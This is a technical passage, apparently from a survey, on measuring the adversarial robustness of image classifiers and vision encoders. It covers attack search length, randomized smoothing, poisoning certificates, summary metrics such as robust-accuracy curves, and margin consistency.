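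For ViT-B/16, a widely used vision transformer, 60.1% of images survived the 10-step search but only 8.4% survived 200 steps. For DINO ViT-S/16, a smaller transformer trained without labels, the longer search lowered survival by only 2.0 percentage points. Across all the encoders, the longer search increased computing time from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours.

To find out whether the short search contains a warning, Huang and colleagues recorded four numbers for each image:

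- M, the score gap between the true class and the runner-up on the clean image
- P, the largest drop in this gap that the gradient predicts within the perturbation limit
- D₁, the actual drop after one step of full size in the direction that the gradient gives
- Dₖ, the largest drop found by a search with k steps, or by the single step if that did better

They combined these into three quantities, all measured in units of the predicted drop:

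margin slack = M / P

one-step shortfall = (P − D₁) / P

drift = (Dₖ − D₁) / P

Slack is the first-order distance estimate divided by the perturbation limit, so a slack of 1.5 means that the gradient puts the boundary 1.5 times as far away as the attack can go. Shortfall is how much less damage the single step does than the gradient predicts, and drift is how much more damage the longer search does than the single step. An image survives exactly when

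slack + shortfall − 1 − drift > 0

Suppose the clean gap is 6, the gradient predicts a drop of 4, and one step lowers the gap by 3. The slack is then 1.5 and the shortfall is 0.25. Of the three terms, only the drift depends on the number of steps. If ten steps lower the gap by 5, the drift is 0.5 and the total is 0.25, so the image keeps its class. If 200 steps lower it by 6.4, the drift is 0.85 and the total is −0.10, so the class changes.

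Huang and colleagues found that the drift after 10 steps predicts which encoders will have the largest loss in survival when the search continues to 200 steps. This doesn't follow from the formula, which only rearranges the definitions. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure from the short search and the later loss in survival.

| Measure from the short search | Correlation with later loss |
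|---|---|
| Median drift | +0.811 |
| Median of Dₖ − D₁, not divided by P | +0.580 |
| Median slack | −0.020 |
| Survival rate | −0.006 |

Evaluations usually report the survival rate, but it did not predict the later loss. This is partly because losses are small at both ends of the scale. An encoder with 5% survival after 10 steps can lose at most 5 points, and a very robust encoder also loses little. Huang and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of survivors that failed later, which does not have this problem. Drift still predicted this share, with a correlation of 0.669.

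Drift shows that the search is still finding better directions. In a sample of 600 perturbations, almost all the differences in drift came from movement at right angles to the original gradient. If leaving the gradient's direction helps a lot within 10 steps, another 190 steps are likely to help more.

A large shortfall can hide a large drift, because the two can cancel out and leave the same score gap after 10 steps as an accurate gradient prediction would. Among images from one encoder with similar slack and similar results after 10 steps, 11 of the 12 with accurate predictions survived 200 steps, compared with 6 of the 18 whose shortfall and drift cancelled out. These groups are small, but a larger test on five encoders gave consistent results. When Huang and colleagues continued the search to 500 steps, none of the 478 images that had survived 200 steps with low shortfall and low drift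 failed, compared with 28% of the 283 survivors with high values of both.

A robustness score from a short search is therefore an overestimate, and the error varies so much between encoders that their ranking can be wrong too. It is safer to run the search at two lengths and check whether the result has settled. If there isn't enough computing time to do this for every encoder, drift can help choose which ones to test further. Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 percentage points in the longer search. The 11 encoders with the highest drift were all among these 17, compared with 5 of the 11 with the best short-search survival, which is about as many as expected by chance.

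The three quantities also help explain why a repair works. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two of the encoders in two ways. The first method makes the network more linear near each image, and the second penalises drift while preserving slack. On the Swin-B encoder, the first method reduced drift more but also reduced slack, and survival after 50 steps rose by 7.5 points. The second kept slack steady and raised survival by 25.7 points.

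The main result held up in several checks. The correlation was 0.882 on 11 further encoders, 0.819 for l-infinity perturbations and 0.905 on the full ImageNet, although the ImageNet test covered only eight encoders. Many of the 42 encoders belong to the same family, so they are not independent. Allowing for this gives a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.95 for the main correlation.

A bigger limitation is that the perturbations are so small. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 norm of 0.25 equals changing every colour value by about a sixth of a level on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The l-infinity limit was 0.375 of a level, less than the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. Huang and colleagues chose such small limits because larger ones defeat most of these encoders, leaving little to compare. Four encoders trained to resist attacks lost nothing between 10 and 200 steps at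 the l2 limit, so the study provides little evidence about how drift behaves in robust models.

### Randomized smoothing

A longer search can only lower the upper bound. To get a lower bound for a large network, Cohen and colleagues use randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier from any base classifier. The new classifier runs the base classifier on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequently predicted class.

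Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class under noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction cannot change within an l2 distance of

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. In practice, one usually replaces p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

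In the proof for two classes, a perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy inputs by δ. The smoothed prediction changes only if this lowers the probability of the top class to one half or less. Cohen and colleagues show that, of all the regions of input space that could contain a share p_A of the original cloud, the one that loses the most probability under the shift has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In this worst case, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Because this bound holds for any shape of boundary, the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network.

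For a flat boundary at distance m, the earlier noise formula gives p_A = Φ(m/σ), so R equals m. Ford and colleagues used the same relation to estimate how far away the nearest error of an ordinary classifier might be. Smoothing provides a guarantee instead of an estimate, but the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original one.

In practice, the procedure has four steps. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the input is a picture of a dog.

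1. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies to find the most common class, here "dog".
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies. Suppose it predicts "dog" for 99,000 of them.
3. Because 99% is only an estimate, calculate a value that the true probability exceeds with high confidence. At 99.9% confidence, this is about 98.9%.
4. Calculate the radius, 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.989) = 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.15. If the value from step 3 is not above one half, give no answer.

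The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies were classified as "dog", the probability in step 3 would be 99.993% and the radius about 1.9. The guarantee also has a chance of being wrong, here at most 1 in 1,000, because it depends on a random sample.

Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet classifiers for this purpose. The table shows the best certified accuracy at each radius and the same smoothed classifier's accuracy on clean images. A change with an l2 norm of 1 could alter 100 colour values by about 25 steps each.

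| Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

At radius 1, smoothing's result is well above the 22.4% that LipNeXt reached seven years later with two billion parameters. But smoothing needs tens of thousands of runs to certify an image, while LipNeXt needs only one.

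The certified radius R applies only to the smoothed classifier and is not a lower bound on the base classifier's input margin. The base classifier may predict "cat" in a small region very close to the picture. If random noise almost never lands in that region, p_A and R stay high, even though a tiny, deliberately chosen change would fool the base classifier. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use the smoothed classifier for real predictions, which takes more computation and lowers accuracy.

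### Certifying CLIP with new labels

New label texts move CLIP's decision boundaries, so every certificate needs recalculating. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023) proposed a faster way to do this, called Open Vocabulary Certification, in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*.

They first tried to reuse certificates from similar label wordings. This saved little time, because the probability of the top class under noise often differed considerably between two wordings, even when their text embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.98.

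Storing the image embeddings did work. The embeddings of the 100,000 noisy copies do not depend on the labels, so the encoder only has to produce them once. A new set of labels only requires comparing the stored embeddings with the new text embeddings and recounting the predictions. On ImageNet, this reduced the time per image from 67 seconds to 1.44 seconds and gave exactly the same radius. The first certificate for an image still takes the full time.

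The stored embeddings take up hundreds of megabytes per image at each noise level. To save space, Nirala and colleagues also tried fitting a multivariate normal distribution to them and sampling from that. This is faster still, but it doesn't prove that the radius is correct, because the real embeddings may not follow a normal distribution, and some of the resulting radii were too large. Lowering the estimated probability by 1% almost always corrected this in their tests, but it also caps the radius at about 2.3σ.

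None of this made CLIP more robust. CLIP learned from clean images, and its certified accuracy fell considerably as the noise increased. The certified radii are measured after preprocessing, which divides each colour value by about 0.27, so a radius of 1 corresponds to about 0.27 in the original image. Nirala and colleagues describe CLIP's robustness on the original image's scale as quite limited.

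### Certifying few-shot classifiers against poisoned examples

An attacker can also leave the test image alone and change the labelled examples that define the classes, which is called poisoning. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents LeFCert, a method that guarantees the predicted class of a clean test input stays the same even if an attacker replaces any T of these examples. The certificate is a number of examples rather than a distance, and it does not cover changes to the test input.

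LeFCert combines example images with label texts. For each class, it calculates the distances from the test embedding to the embeddings of the examples, discards the largest and smallest, and adds up the rest. It then adds a term for the distance from the test embedding to the label text. This term has more weight if the class's examples are far from their own label text, again after discarding the extremes. LeFCert predicts the class with the lowest total.

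Discarding the extreme distances limits the effect of a few poisoned examples. Suppose there are two classes with five examples each, and the method keeps only the middle distance. Ignoring the text term, suppose the distances are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for class A and 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 for class B. The method predicts class A because its middle distance is 0.3, compared with 0.8 for class B. An attacker who replaces two examples of class A can raise its middle distance to at most 0.5. Replacing two examples of class B can lower its middle distance to no less than 0.6. Replacing one of each can change the middle distances to 0.4 and 0.7. Class A is still closer in every case, so the prediction is certified for T = 2. With three poisoned examples in class A, the attacker can make its middle distance as large as the distance measure allows.

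Lai and colleagues tested LeFCert on CLIP embeddings with five classes and ten examples per class. On a subset of ImageNet, LeFCert classified 98% of test images correctly. Its certified accuracy for T = 3 was 92%, compared with 70% for an earlier method that does not use the label texts. For T = 5, both methods had a certified accuracy of 0%. There were only 50 test images, so each one counts for two percentage points.

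A variant called LeFCert-L assumes a weaker attacker, who can change T examples but each only slightly, here by an l2 norm of at most 0.1. The certificate needs a bound on how far such a change can move an embedding, and ordinary CLIP encoders have no useful bound. Lai and colleagues get one by smoothing the encoder instead of the classifier, averaging the embeddings of many noisy copies of each image. They use a result from Mikhail Pautov and colleagues, which shows that the averaged encoder has a Lipschitz constant of √(2/π)/σ if the original embeddings have length 1. With σ = 1, the constant is about 0.80, so a change of 0.1 to an example can move its embedding by at most 0.08.

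Dividing an embedding margin by the same constant could give a certified radius for the test input. With σ = 1, a margin of 0.3 would give a radius of 0.3/0.80, or about 0.38. But the margin would have to be measured between the averaged embeddings, which have length less than 1 and may be closer together. The constant also holds only for the exact average, whereas Lai and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies.

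The noise lowered clean accuracy on the same images from 98% to 84%. Cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, raised it to 96%. This version had a certified accuracy of 48% even with seven slightly altered examples, but it took about an hour for the 50 test images, while LeFCert took five seconds.

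## How individual margins become a robustness score

A test set gives one margin per input, but people choosing between models usually want a single number. Different ways of reducing the margins to one number can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Summaries of a set of margins

Take the signed input margin of every test input, which is negative when the prediction is wrong. Four summaries are common:

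- The minimum is the margin of the worst input. One wrong prediction makes it negative, so on a realistic test set it reveals little.
- The mean adds up all the margins and divides by the number of inputs.
- The median is the middle margin when they are sorted by size.
- The share above a threshold e is the fraction of inputs whose signed margin is larger than e.

The last of these is robust accuracy at size e, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to size e. These are the inputs with a signed margin above e. At e = 0, robust accuracy is ordinary accuracy.

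Suppose two models each classify ten images correctly. Model A has five margins of 0.02 and five of 0.60, while all ten of model B's margins are 0.20.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Robust accuracy at e = 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| Robust accuracy at e = 0.3 | 50% | 0% |

A has the higher mean and median, but B is the better choice if perturbations stay below 0.1. If they can reach 0.3, A still classifies half of its images correctly, while B may misclassify all of them. A's median is also fragile, since changing one margin from 0.60 to 0.02 would lower it from 0.31 to 0.02.

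### The robust-accuracy curve

Plotting robust accuracy against e avoids choosing one threshold. A's curve falls from 100% to 50% at 0.02 and to zero at 0.60. B's stays at 100% until 0.20 and then drops to zero, so the curves cross there.

The curve of accuracy against perturbation size preserves every positive margin, but not which input it belongs to. Each of the n inputs adds a strip of height 1/n that is as long as its margin, so the area under the curve is the mean margin, with wrong predictions counted as zero. The mean therefore gives equal weight to every perturbation size, including sizes that may never occur in use.

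*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends drawing this curve, which only requires sorting the distances found by an attack. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed the curves so that conclusions would not depend on one threshold. Most researchers did not adopt them at once. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, checked 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one threshold.

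The curves of some real models cross. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 with l-infinity perturbations. When each colour value could change by up to one step out of 255, adversarial training had the highest robust accuracy, 62%, compared with 57% for a method that trains on a provable bound. With up to eight steps, adversarial training was the worst of the four at 8%, and the provable-bound method was the best at 27%. They also proved that, for any two lists of thresholds with none in common, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier has higher robust accuracy at every threshold on the first list and the other does at every threshold on the second.

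A curve can also show that training targeted a particular perturbation size. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, some models' curves changed slope at about the perturbation size used in training. Training may have moved the boundary only just beyond that size.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found the same instability in a much larger comparison. When they changed e from a standard benchmark's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the l2 ranking. They propose a ranking that needs no choice of e. At each perturbation size, they take the highest robust accuracy any compared model reaches, then score each model by its total gap to this "defense frontier".

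This is a fair way to get one ranking, but it does not remove the choice between A and B. Their joint frontier is 100% up to 0.20 and 50% up to 0.60, with an area of 0.40. If the gap is the area between the frontier and a model's curve, it is 0.09 for A and 0.20 for B, so A ranks first. More generally, when models share a frontier and range, the one with the smallest gap has the largest area under its curve and therefore the highest mean.

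### Minimum margin or average margin

Wu and Yu argued in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 workshop paper, that the average margin indicates robustness better than the minimum. They started from a theorem by Daniel Soudry and colleagues, which shows that if a flat boundary can separate two classes, training a linear classifier by gradient descent leads to the boundary with the largest minimum margin. Wu and Yu trained such a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The minimum margin rose throughout training, as the theorem predicts, but the average margin fell sharply at the start and kept falling, because the boundary moved away from the few hardest images and closer to most of the others. They found the same pattern in several other models on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

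They then designed a training penalty that rewards a larger average margin in embedding space while limiting the network's sensitivity. The penalty ignores any increase in a margin beyond a set limit, because a few very large margins could otherwise dominate the average. The table compares training with this penalty to ordinary training and to limiting sensitivity alone, for a convolutional network on MNIST.

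| Training | Average margin | Robust accuracy at 1.0 | Robust accuracy at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.01 | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| Sensitivity limit only | 1.34 | 87.8% | 27.0% |
| Average-margin penalty | 1.40 | 97.6% | 97.3% |

The second row looks like a counterexample to their own argument, since the average margin is higher than with ordinary training but robust accuracy at 2.0 is far lower. It is weak evidence against the average margin, though, because the figures for ordinary training are inconsistent. If 87.5% of the images had margins above 2, the average would have to be at least about 1.75, not 1.01. The averages come from an approximate lower bound on the distance, and the robust accuracies come from a PGD attack. The attack probably missed many class changes, since Khan and colleagues found an average distance of only 0.91 for an ordinary network on the same digits.

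*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger case against averages. The average certified radius is the mean of the radii that smoothing guarantees, with wrong predictions counted as zero. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input is right half the time on a balanced two-class problem, and no perturbation can change its answer, so half of its margins are infinite. In practice, the number of noisy copies limits the radius. Even so, with noise of σ = 1 and 200 copies, this classifier's average radius is 0.913, slightly higher than the 0.909 of a classifier that is right on every input, with 90% of the noisy copies classified correctly.

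The certified radius also grows very unevenly with the share of copies classified correctly. For σ = 1, raising that share from 99% to 99.9% increases an image's radius from 2.3 to 3.0. This adds as much to the average as raising another image's share from zero to 76%. Training can therefore achieve a high average radius by neglecting hard images.

To show that the average radius can mislead, Sun and colleagues built a training method that discards hard images and concentrates on easy ones. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it raised the average radius from 0.562, the result of training on noisy images alone, to 0.760, the best in their comparison. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, but accuracy at radius zero fell from 68.7% to 59.3%. They recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii instead of the average.

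A few very large margins do not affect the median, but the median does not show how low the margins of the worst inputs are. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, therefore also report the share of margins at or below zero and the mean of the lowest tenth. They tested 20 encoders for microscope images of tissue. Their margin is positive if an image's embedding is closer to images of the same tissue type from other hospitals than to images of a different type from the same hospital, so it is not a distance to a decision boundary.

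Choosing an encoder by its median margin can mean picking the one with many more vulnerable images. In the main test, Midnight-12k had a slightly higher median margin than H-optimus-1 (0.11 compared with 0.08). But 35% of its margins were at or below zero, compared with 22% for H-optimus-1, and its lowest tenth averaged −0.35, compared with −0.14.

### Scores based on class geometry

Measuring an input's margin takes many runs of the model. Two scores avoid this by measuring only how the embeddings of clean inputs cluster. Both are based on the assumption that embeddings are far from the decision boundary if each class is compact and the classes are far apart.

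Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *ROBY*, introduced the earlier score. Let aᵢ be the average distance from the embeddings in class i to their centre, and let dᵢⱼ be the distance between the centres of classes i and j, with both rescaled to a common range. For each pair of classes,

ROBYᵢⱼ = aᵢ + aⱼ − dᵢⱼ

The final score is the average over all pairs, again after rescaling. If each class were a ball with radius aᵢ, the formula would give the overlap between two balls, so a lower score should mean a more robust model. One equation in the paper subtracts the spread from 1, which would give scattered classes better scores, but the published algorithm uses the spread itself, like the formula above.

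Chen and colleagues computed ROBY for ten networks on each of three image collections and compared it with the success rate of PGD attacks. The Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, was between 0.89 and 0.98. Computing ROBY took about 1% as long as running the attacks.

Adversarial training should lower the score, and it did in 29 of 30 cases, but often only slightly. For one CIFAR-10 network, the score fell from 0.4138 to 0.4133. On MNIST, a MobileNetV2 trained without adversarial examples scored 0.295, better than any of the nine other networks after adversarial training, even though the l-infinity attack succeeded on 66% of its images. That ranking is hard to believe because adversarial training prepares a network for this attack.

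Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, point out that ROBY rescales separately within each model, so scores from different models are not on the same scale. In their tests on MNIST, ROBY ranked MobileNetV2 as the least robust of six networks, although attacks succeeded less often on it than on four of the others.

Their replacement, the Robustness Difference Index, uses two averages. IntraD is the average distance from embeddings to the centre of their class. InterD is the average distance from the class centres to the mean of those centres. The score is

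RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

RDI lies between −1 and 1, and higher values should mean more robustness. If InterD is 4 and IntraD is 1, RDI is (4 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Multiplying every embedding by ten does not change RDI. RDI assigns images to classes by the model's predictions rather than the true labels, so a misclassified image counts as a member of the predicted class.

Song and colleagues tested RDI on five image collections and one set of speech commands, with five to seven networks for each. In all six cases, ranking the networks by RDI gave the same order as ranking them by resistance to attack. RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack.

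This match is impressive, but clean accuracy may explain part of it. Ranking the six CIFAR-100 networks by clean accuracy gives the same order, though this explanation does not work for MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the accuracy order is different. Each collection also had few networks. Apart from one attack without a fixed limit, the image tests used a single perturbation size e per collection, so they could not show whether the order changes with e.

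A bigger problem is that neither score measures how sensitive the encoder is to changes in its input. Suppose two encoders give identical embeddings for every clean test image. The images fall into two classes whose centres are 8 apart, so the boundary is about 4 from a typical embedding. A small perturbation moves the first encoder's embeddings by at most 0.01 but can move the second's by 5 towards the boundary. ROBY and RDI are the same for both encoders, yet the perturbation can change only the second encoder's predictions.

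*On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that something close to this happens in real networks. When ordinary training continues long enough, the embeddings of each class's training images converge towards a single point, and the class centres spread out at equal angles. On those images, IntraD would be close to zero and RDI close to its maximum of 1. But an attack that changed each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 moved the embeddings close to the centre of another class and reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of similar size hardly disturbed the clusters.

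Networks trained with TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, were robust without such compact classes. Their measured departure from the ideal arrangement was roughly ten times that of networks given standard adversarial training. Compact, well-separated classes are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. But Su and colleagues did not calculate RDI, and the clusters are much looser on test images, which ROBY and RDI use. Their results disprove the general assumption behind the scores but do not invalidate the rankings that Song and colleagues found.

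One can measure how far embeddings move by perturbing some inputs. For each image, Liu and colleagues take the largest distance between the embeddings of any two edited versions and divide it by 2. A score of 0.05 means that no two versions are more than 0.10 apart. If the original image is one of those versions and its embedding margin is above 0.10, none of the edits can change its class.

### Boundary thickness

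Two models can have the same decision boundary but differ in how quickly their confidence changes near it. *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (Yang, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) measures this difference along a straight line between two inputs that the model assigns to classes i and j. At each point on the line, g is the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. The boundary thickness is the length of the part of the line where g is between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over many pairs of inputs.

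Their main experiments use α = 0 and β = 0.75. The first input comes from the training set, and the second is an attacked version of it that the model assigns to another class. If g falls from 0.9 to −0.9 along a line of length 1 and lies between 0 and 0.75 for a fifth of the way, the pair has a thickness of 0.2.

The margin is a special case of thickness. When α is 0, β is 1, and the second input is the closest point to the first on the boundary with class j, g stays between 0 and 1 along the line between them, so the thickness equals the first input's distance to that boundary. Taking the smallest of these distances over all inputs and rival classes, instead of the average, gives the minimum margin.

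Yang and colleagues compared networks trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. Boundaries were thickest after mixup, which trains on blends of two images with blended labels, thinner after ordinary training, and thinnest after training without weight decay. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, followed the same order. In a second experiment with adversarially trained networks, thickness distinguished the more robust networks from the less robust ones, while the average margin did not. The minimum margin was almost zero for every network. The margins were approximated along the direction of an attack.

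A weakness of thickness is that, unlike the margin, it depends on the scale of the logits. For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, the thickness between α = 0 and β = 0.75 is 1.95/‖w‖. Weight decay makes weights smaller, so it can thicken a boundary without moving it. Part of the difference in thickness between models trained with and without weight decay may therefore come from scale.

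### Reading and comparing scores

A robustness score is only interpretable if its report answers six questions:

- What is the readout? A score for an encoder alone is incomplete.
- Which norm measures the perturbation? In one comparison by Risse and colleagues, a model was more robust than another at a typical l-infinity threshold and less robust at a typical l2 threshold.
- Is the distance in input space or embedding space?
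- What are the units? Pixel values may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255, and preprocessing may rescale them again. For embeddings, the report should state whether they have length 1.
- How do wrong predictions count? Suppose a model has eight correct predictions with margins of 0.5 and two wrong ones with margins of −0.5. The mean is 0.30 with signed margins, 0.40 if errors count as zero and 0.50 if the calculation leaves them out.
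- Is the figure exact, a bound or an estimate? Distances found by attacks are upper bounds, certified radii are lower bounds, and gradient estimates can be too high or too low.

How wrong predictions are counted also matters for attack results. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calculates the attack success rate only from inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, but accuracy under attack from all inputs. If a model is 80% accurate and an attack changes half of its correct predictions, the success rate is 50% and the accuracy under attack is 40%, not the 50% you would get by subtracting the success rate from 100%.

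Embedding margins are directly comparable between two readouts on the same frozen encoder, because each perturbation moves the embedding identically for both. They are not directly comparable between different encoders, even if all embeddings have length 1. A valid comparison between encoders uses input margins, or divides each embedding margin by how far the same perturbations move that encoder's embeddings towards the boundary.

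Input margins are comparable between models if the test inputs, norm, units and treatment of errors are the same. The searches for the boundary must also be equally thorough, since a weak one such as Empirical Boundary Distance can rank models wrongly. Scores from different datasets are rarely comparable. Song and colleagues limited most attacks to perturbations of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, so similar success rates on the two datasets would not mean similar robustness.

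Results at the same e may not be comparable if the attacks differ. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained small MNIST networks against three kinds of one-step attack. One attack, FGSM, changes every pixel by e. Another scales the gradient so that only the largest change equals e, which leaves most pixels nearly unchanged. At the same e, FGSM lowered an undefended network's accuracy by 23.2 percentage points, while the scaled attack lowered it by only 5.5.

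Ismalej and colleagues tested each defended network on the attack it was trained against, and the one trained against the scaled attack lost the least accuracy. But when they applied the same three attacks to every network, the representations of the network trained against the scaled attack moved the farthest of the three defended types at the larger values of e. They divided each movement by the typical distance between clean points so that a network's scale did not affect the result. However, they measured the movements on a three-dimensional map of the embeddings, so the results cannot be compared directly with an embedding margin.

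Bounds can sometimes settle a comparison even when the exact margins are unknown. Suppose model A has a certified accuracy of 60% at perturbation size e, and an attack of the same size and norm leaves model B with 55% accuracy on the same inputs. A then has the higher robust accuracy on those inputs, because its true figure is at least 60% and B's is at most 55%. If both figures came from attacks, a stronger attack on A could reverse the order.

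## How well margins predict which inputs and models fail

A margin is a useful warning if it is quick to compute and is small for inputs that the model would misclassify after a small perturbation. The input margin is small for these inputs by definition, but estimating it takes a long search for each input. The logit margin takes only one run of the model to compute, and it can replace the input margin if both rank inputs in the same order.

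### Margin consistency

Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs, the one with the smaller input margin also has the smaller logit margin. Only the order has to match, so one image can be twice as far from the boundary as another and have a logit margin five times as large.

An input is vulnerable to perturbations of size e if its input margin is e or less. A warning system can try to detect these inputs by flagging every input whose logit margin is at or below a threshold λ. According to a theorem, a model is margin-consistent if and only if, for every e, some λ flags all the vulnerable inputs and no others.

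To illustrate the proof, suppose three images have input margins of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 and logit margins of 1, 2 and 4. If e is 0.03, the first two images are vulnerable, and λ is 2, the logit margin of the vulnerable image with the largest input margin. In a margin-consistent model, images with larger input margins also have larger logit margins, so every vulnerable image has a logit margin of at most 2 and every robust image has one above 2. Choosing λ this way works for any finite set of images.

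If the model is not margin-consistent, the input margin and logit margin rank at least one pair of images in opposite orders. In the example, swapping the last two logit margins gives the second image 4 and the third 2. Any threshold high enough to flag the second image, which is vulnerable, then also flags the third, which is not. The same failure occurs for any such pair when e equals the smaller of its two input margins.

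The theorem does not give the value of λ, which differs between models. To find it, one has to attack a sample of images and see which logit margin best separates the vulnerable ones from the rest.

### Tests on robustly trained networks

Real models are only partly margin-consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues measure how consistent they are with the Kendall correlation, which is the share of input pairs that both margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A correlation of 0.75 means the orders match for 87.5% of pairs.

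They tested 32 networks made robust to attack with other researchers' methods, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. For each of the 10,000 test images, they estimated the input margin with FAB, which searches for the nearest class change. To check the estimates, they calculated the share of images that were correctly classified and had estimated margins above 8/255. They then compared this share with the robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The two figures differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100.

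For 30 of the 32 networks, the Kendall correlation was between 0.68 and 0.86. The logit margin separated images vulnerable at 8/255 from the others with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.98. A threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the robust ones.

The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 networks trained with methods designed to enlarge input margins, one from Ding and colleagues and the other from Xu and colleagues. Two networks are too few to show that these methods caused the poor match, but they do show that large margins are not always informative. The network trained with Xu and colleagues' method had the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19, yet its logit margins were among the worst at identifying which images were vulnerable.

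Uneven spacing between the class vectors does not explain the exceptions. Replacing the logit margin with the exact embedding margin raised the correlations only from 0.28 to 0.32 and from 0.43 to 0.45.

Ngnawé and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the input margin from the embedding, using 5,000 training images whose margins they had estimated with adversarial attacks. They call the network's output a pseudo-margin.

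| Network | Score | Kendall correlation | AUC | Robust images flagged when catching 95% of vulnerable ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.67 | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.88 | 51% |
| Xu and colleagues | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.83 | 83% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.94 | 33% |

The embeddings therefore contained information about the input margin that the logit margin lacked. The pseudo-margin recovered part of this information, but it still did worse than the logit margin did in most other networks.

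Margin consistency also makes it possible to estimate robust accuracy with less computation. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images to choose a threshold λ, then counted how many of the 10,000 test images were classified correctly with a logit margin above λ. This gave accurate estimates for the margin-consistent networks but not for the two exceptions.

### When the two orders agree

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that input margins and embedding margins rank inputs in the same order when the encoder stretches distances by about the same factor near every input, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. If two images have input margins of 0.01 and 0.03 and the factor is 10 near both, their embedding margins are 0.1 and 0.3, and the order is preserved. If the factor is 30 near the first image and 5 near the second, the embedding margins are 0.30 and 0.15, and the order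 reverses. A Lipschitz constant of 30 allows both cases, because it limits only how large the factor can be.

The measurements fit this explanation. The input margin correlated with how far the embedding moved when the image moved to the nearest point where its predicted class changes, and this embedding distance correlated with the logit margin.

Very long training could remove the agreement between logit margins and input margins, because inputs whose embeddings had converged to the same point would all have the same logit margin, whatever their input margins. Models with such compact embeddings do better on scores such as RDI, which ranked small groups of networks in the right order. The compactness that helps these scores compare models could therefore make it harder to compare inputs within a model by their logit margins.

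For one adversarially trained network, 99% of the attacked images had logit margins below 0.06, far under the warning threshold of 11.04. But the attack searched for the smallest change that flips the class, so these images lay almost on the boundary. An attacker who pushes an image well past the boundary can give it a large logit margin in the wrong class.

All 32 networks were trained for robustness, so the result does not extend to ordinary encoders. An ordinary network can lose nearly all its accuracy under attack, leaving almost no robust inputs for a threshold to separate. Its stretching may also be less even. When Huang and colleagues attacked 42 mostly ordinary encoders, drift predicted which ones would lose the most in a longer search, but the clean score gap divided by the predicted drop did not.

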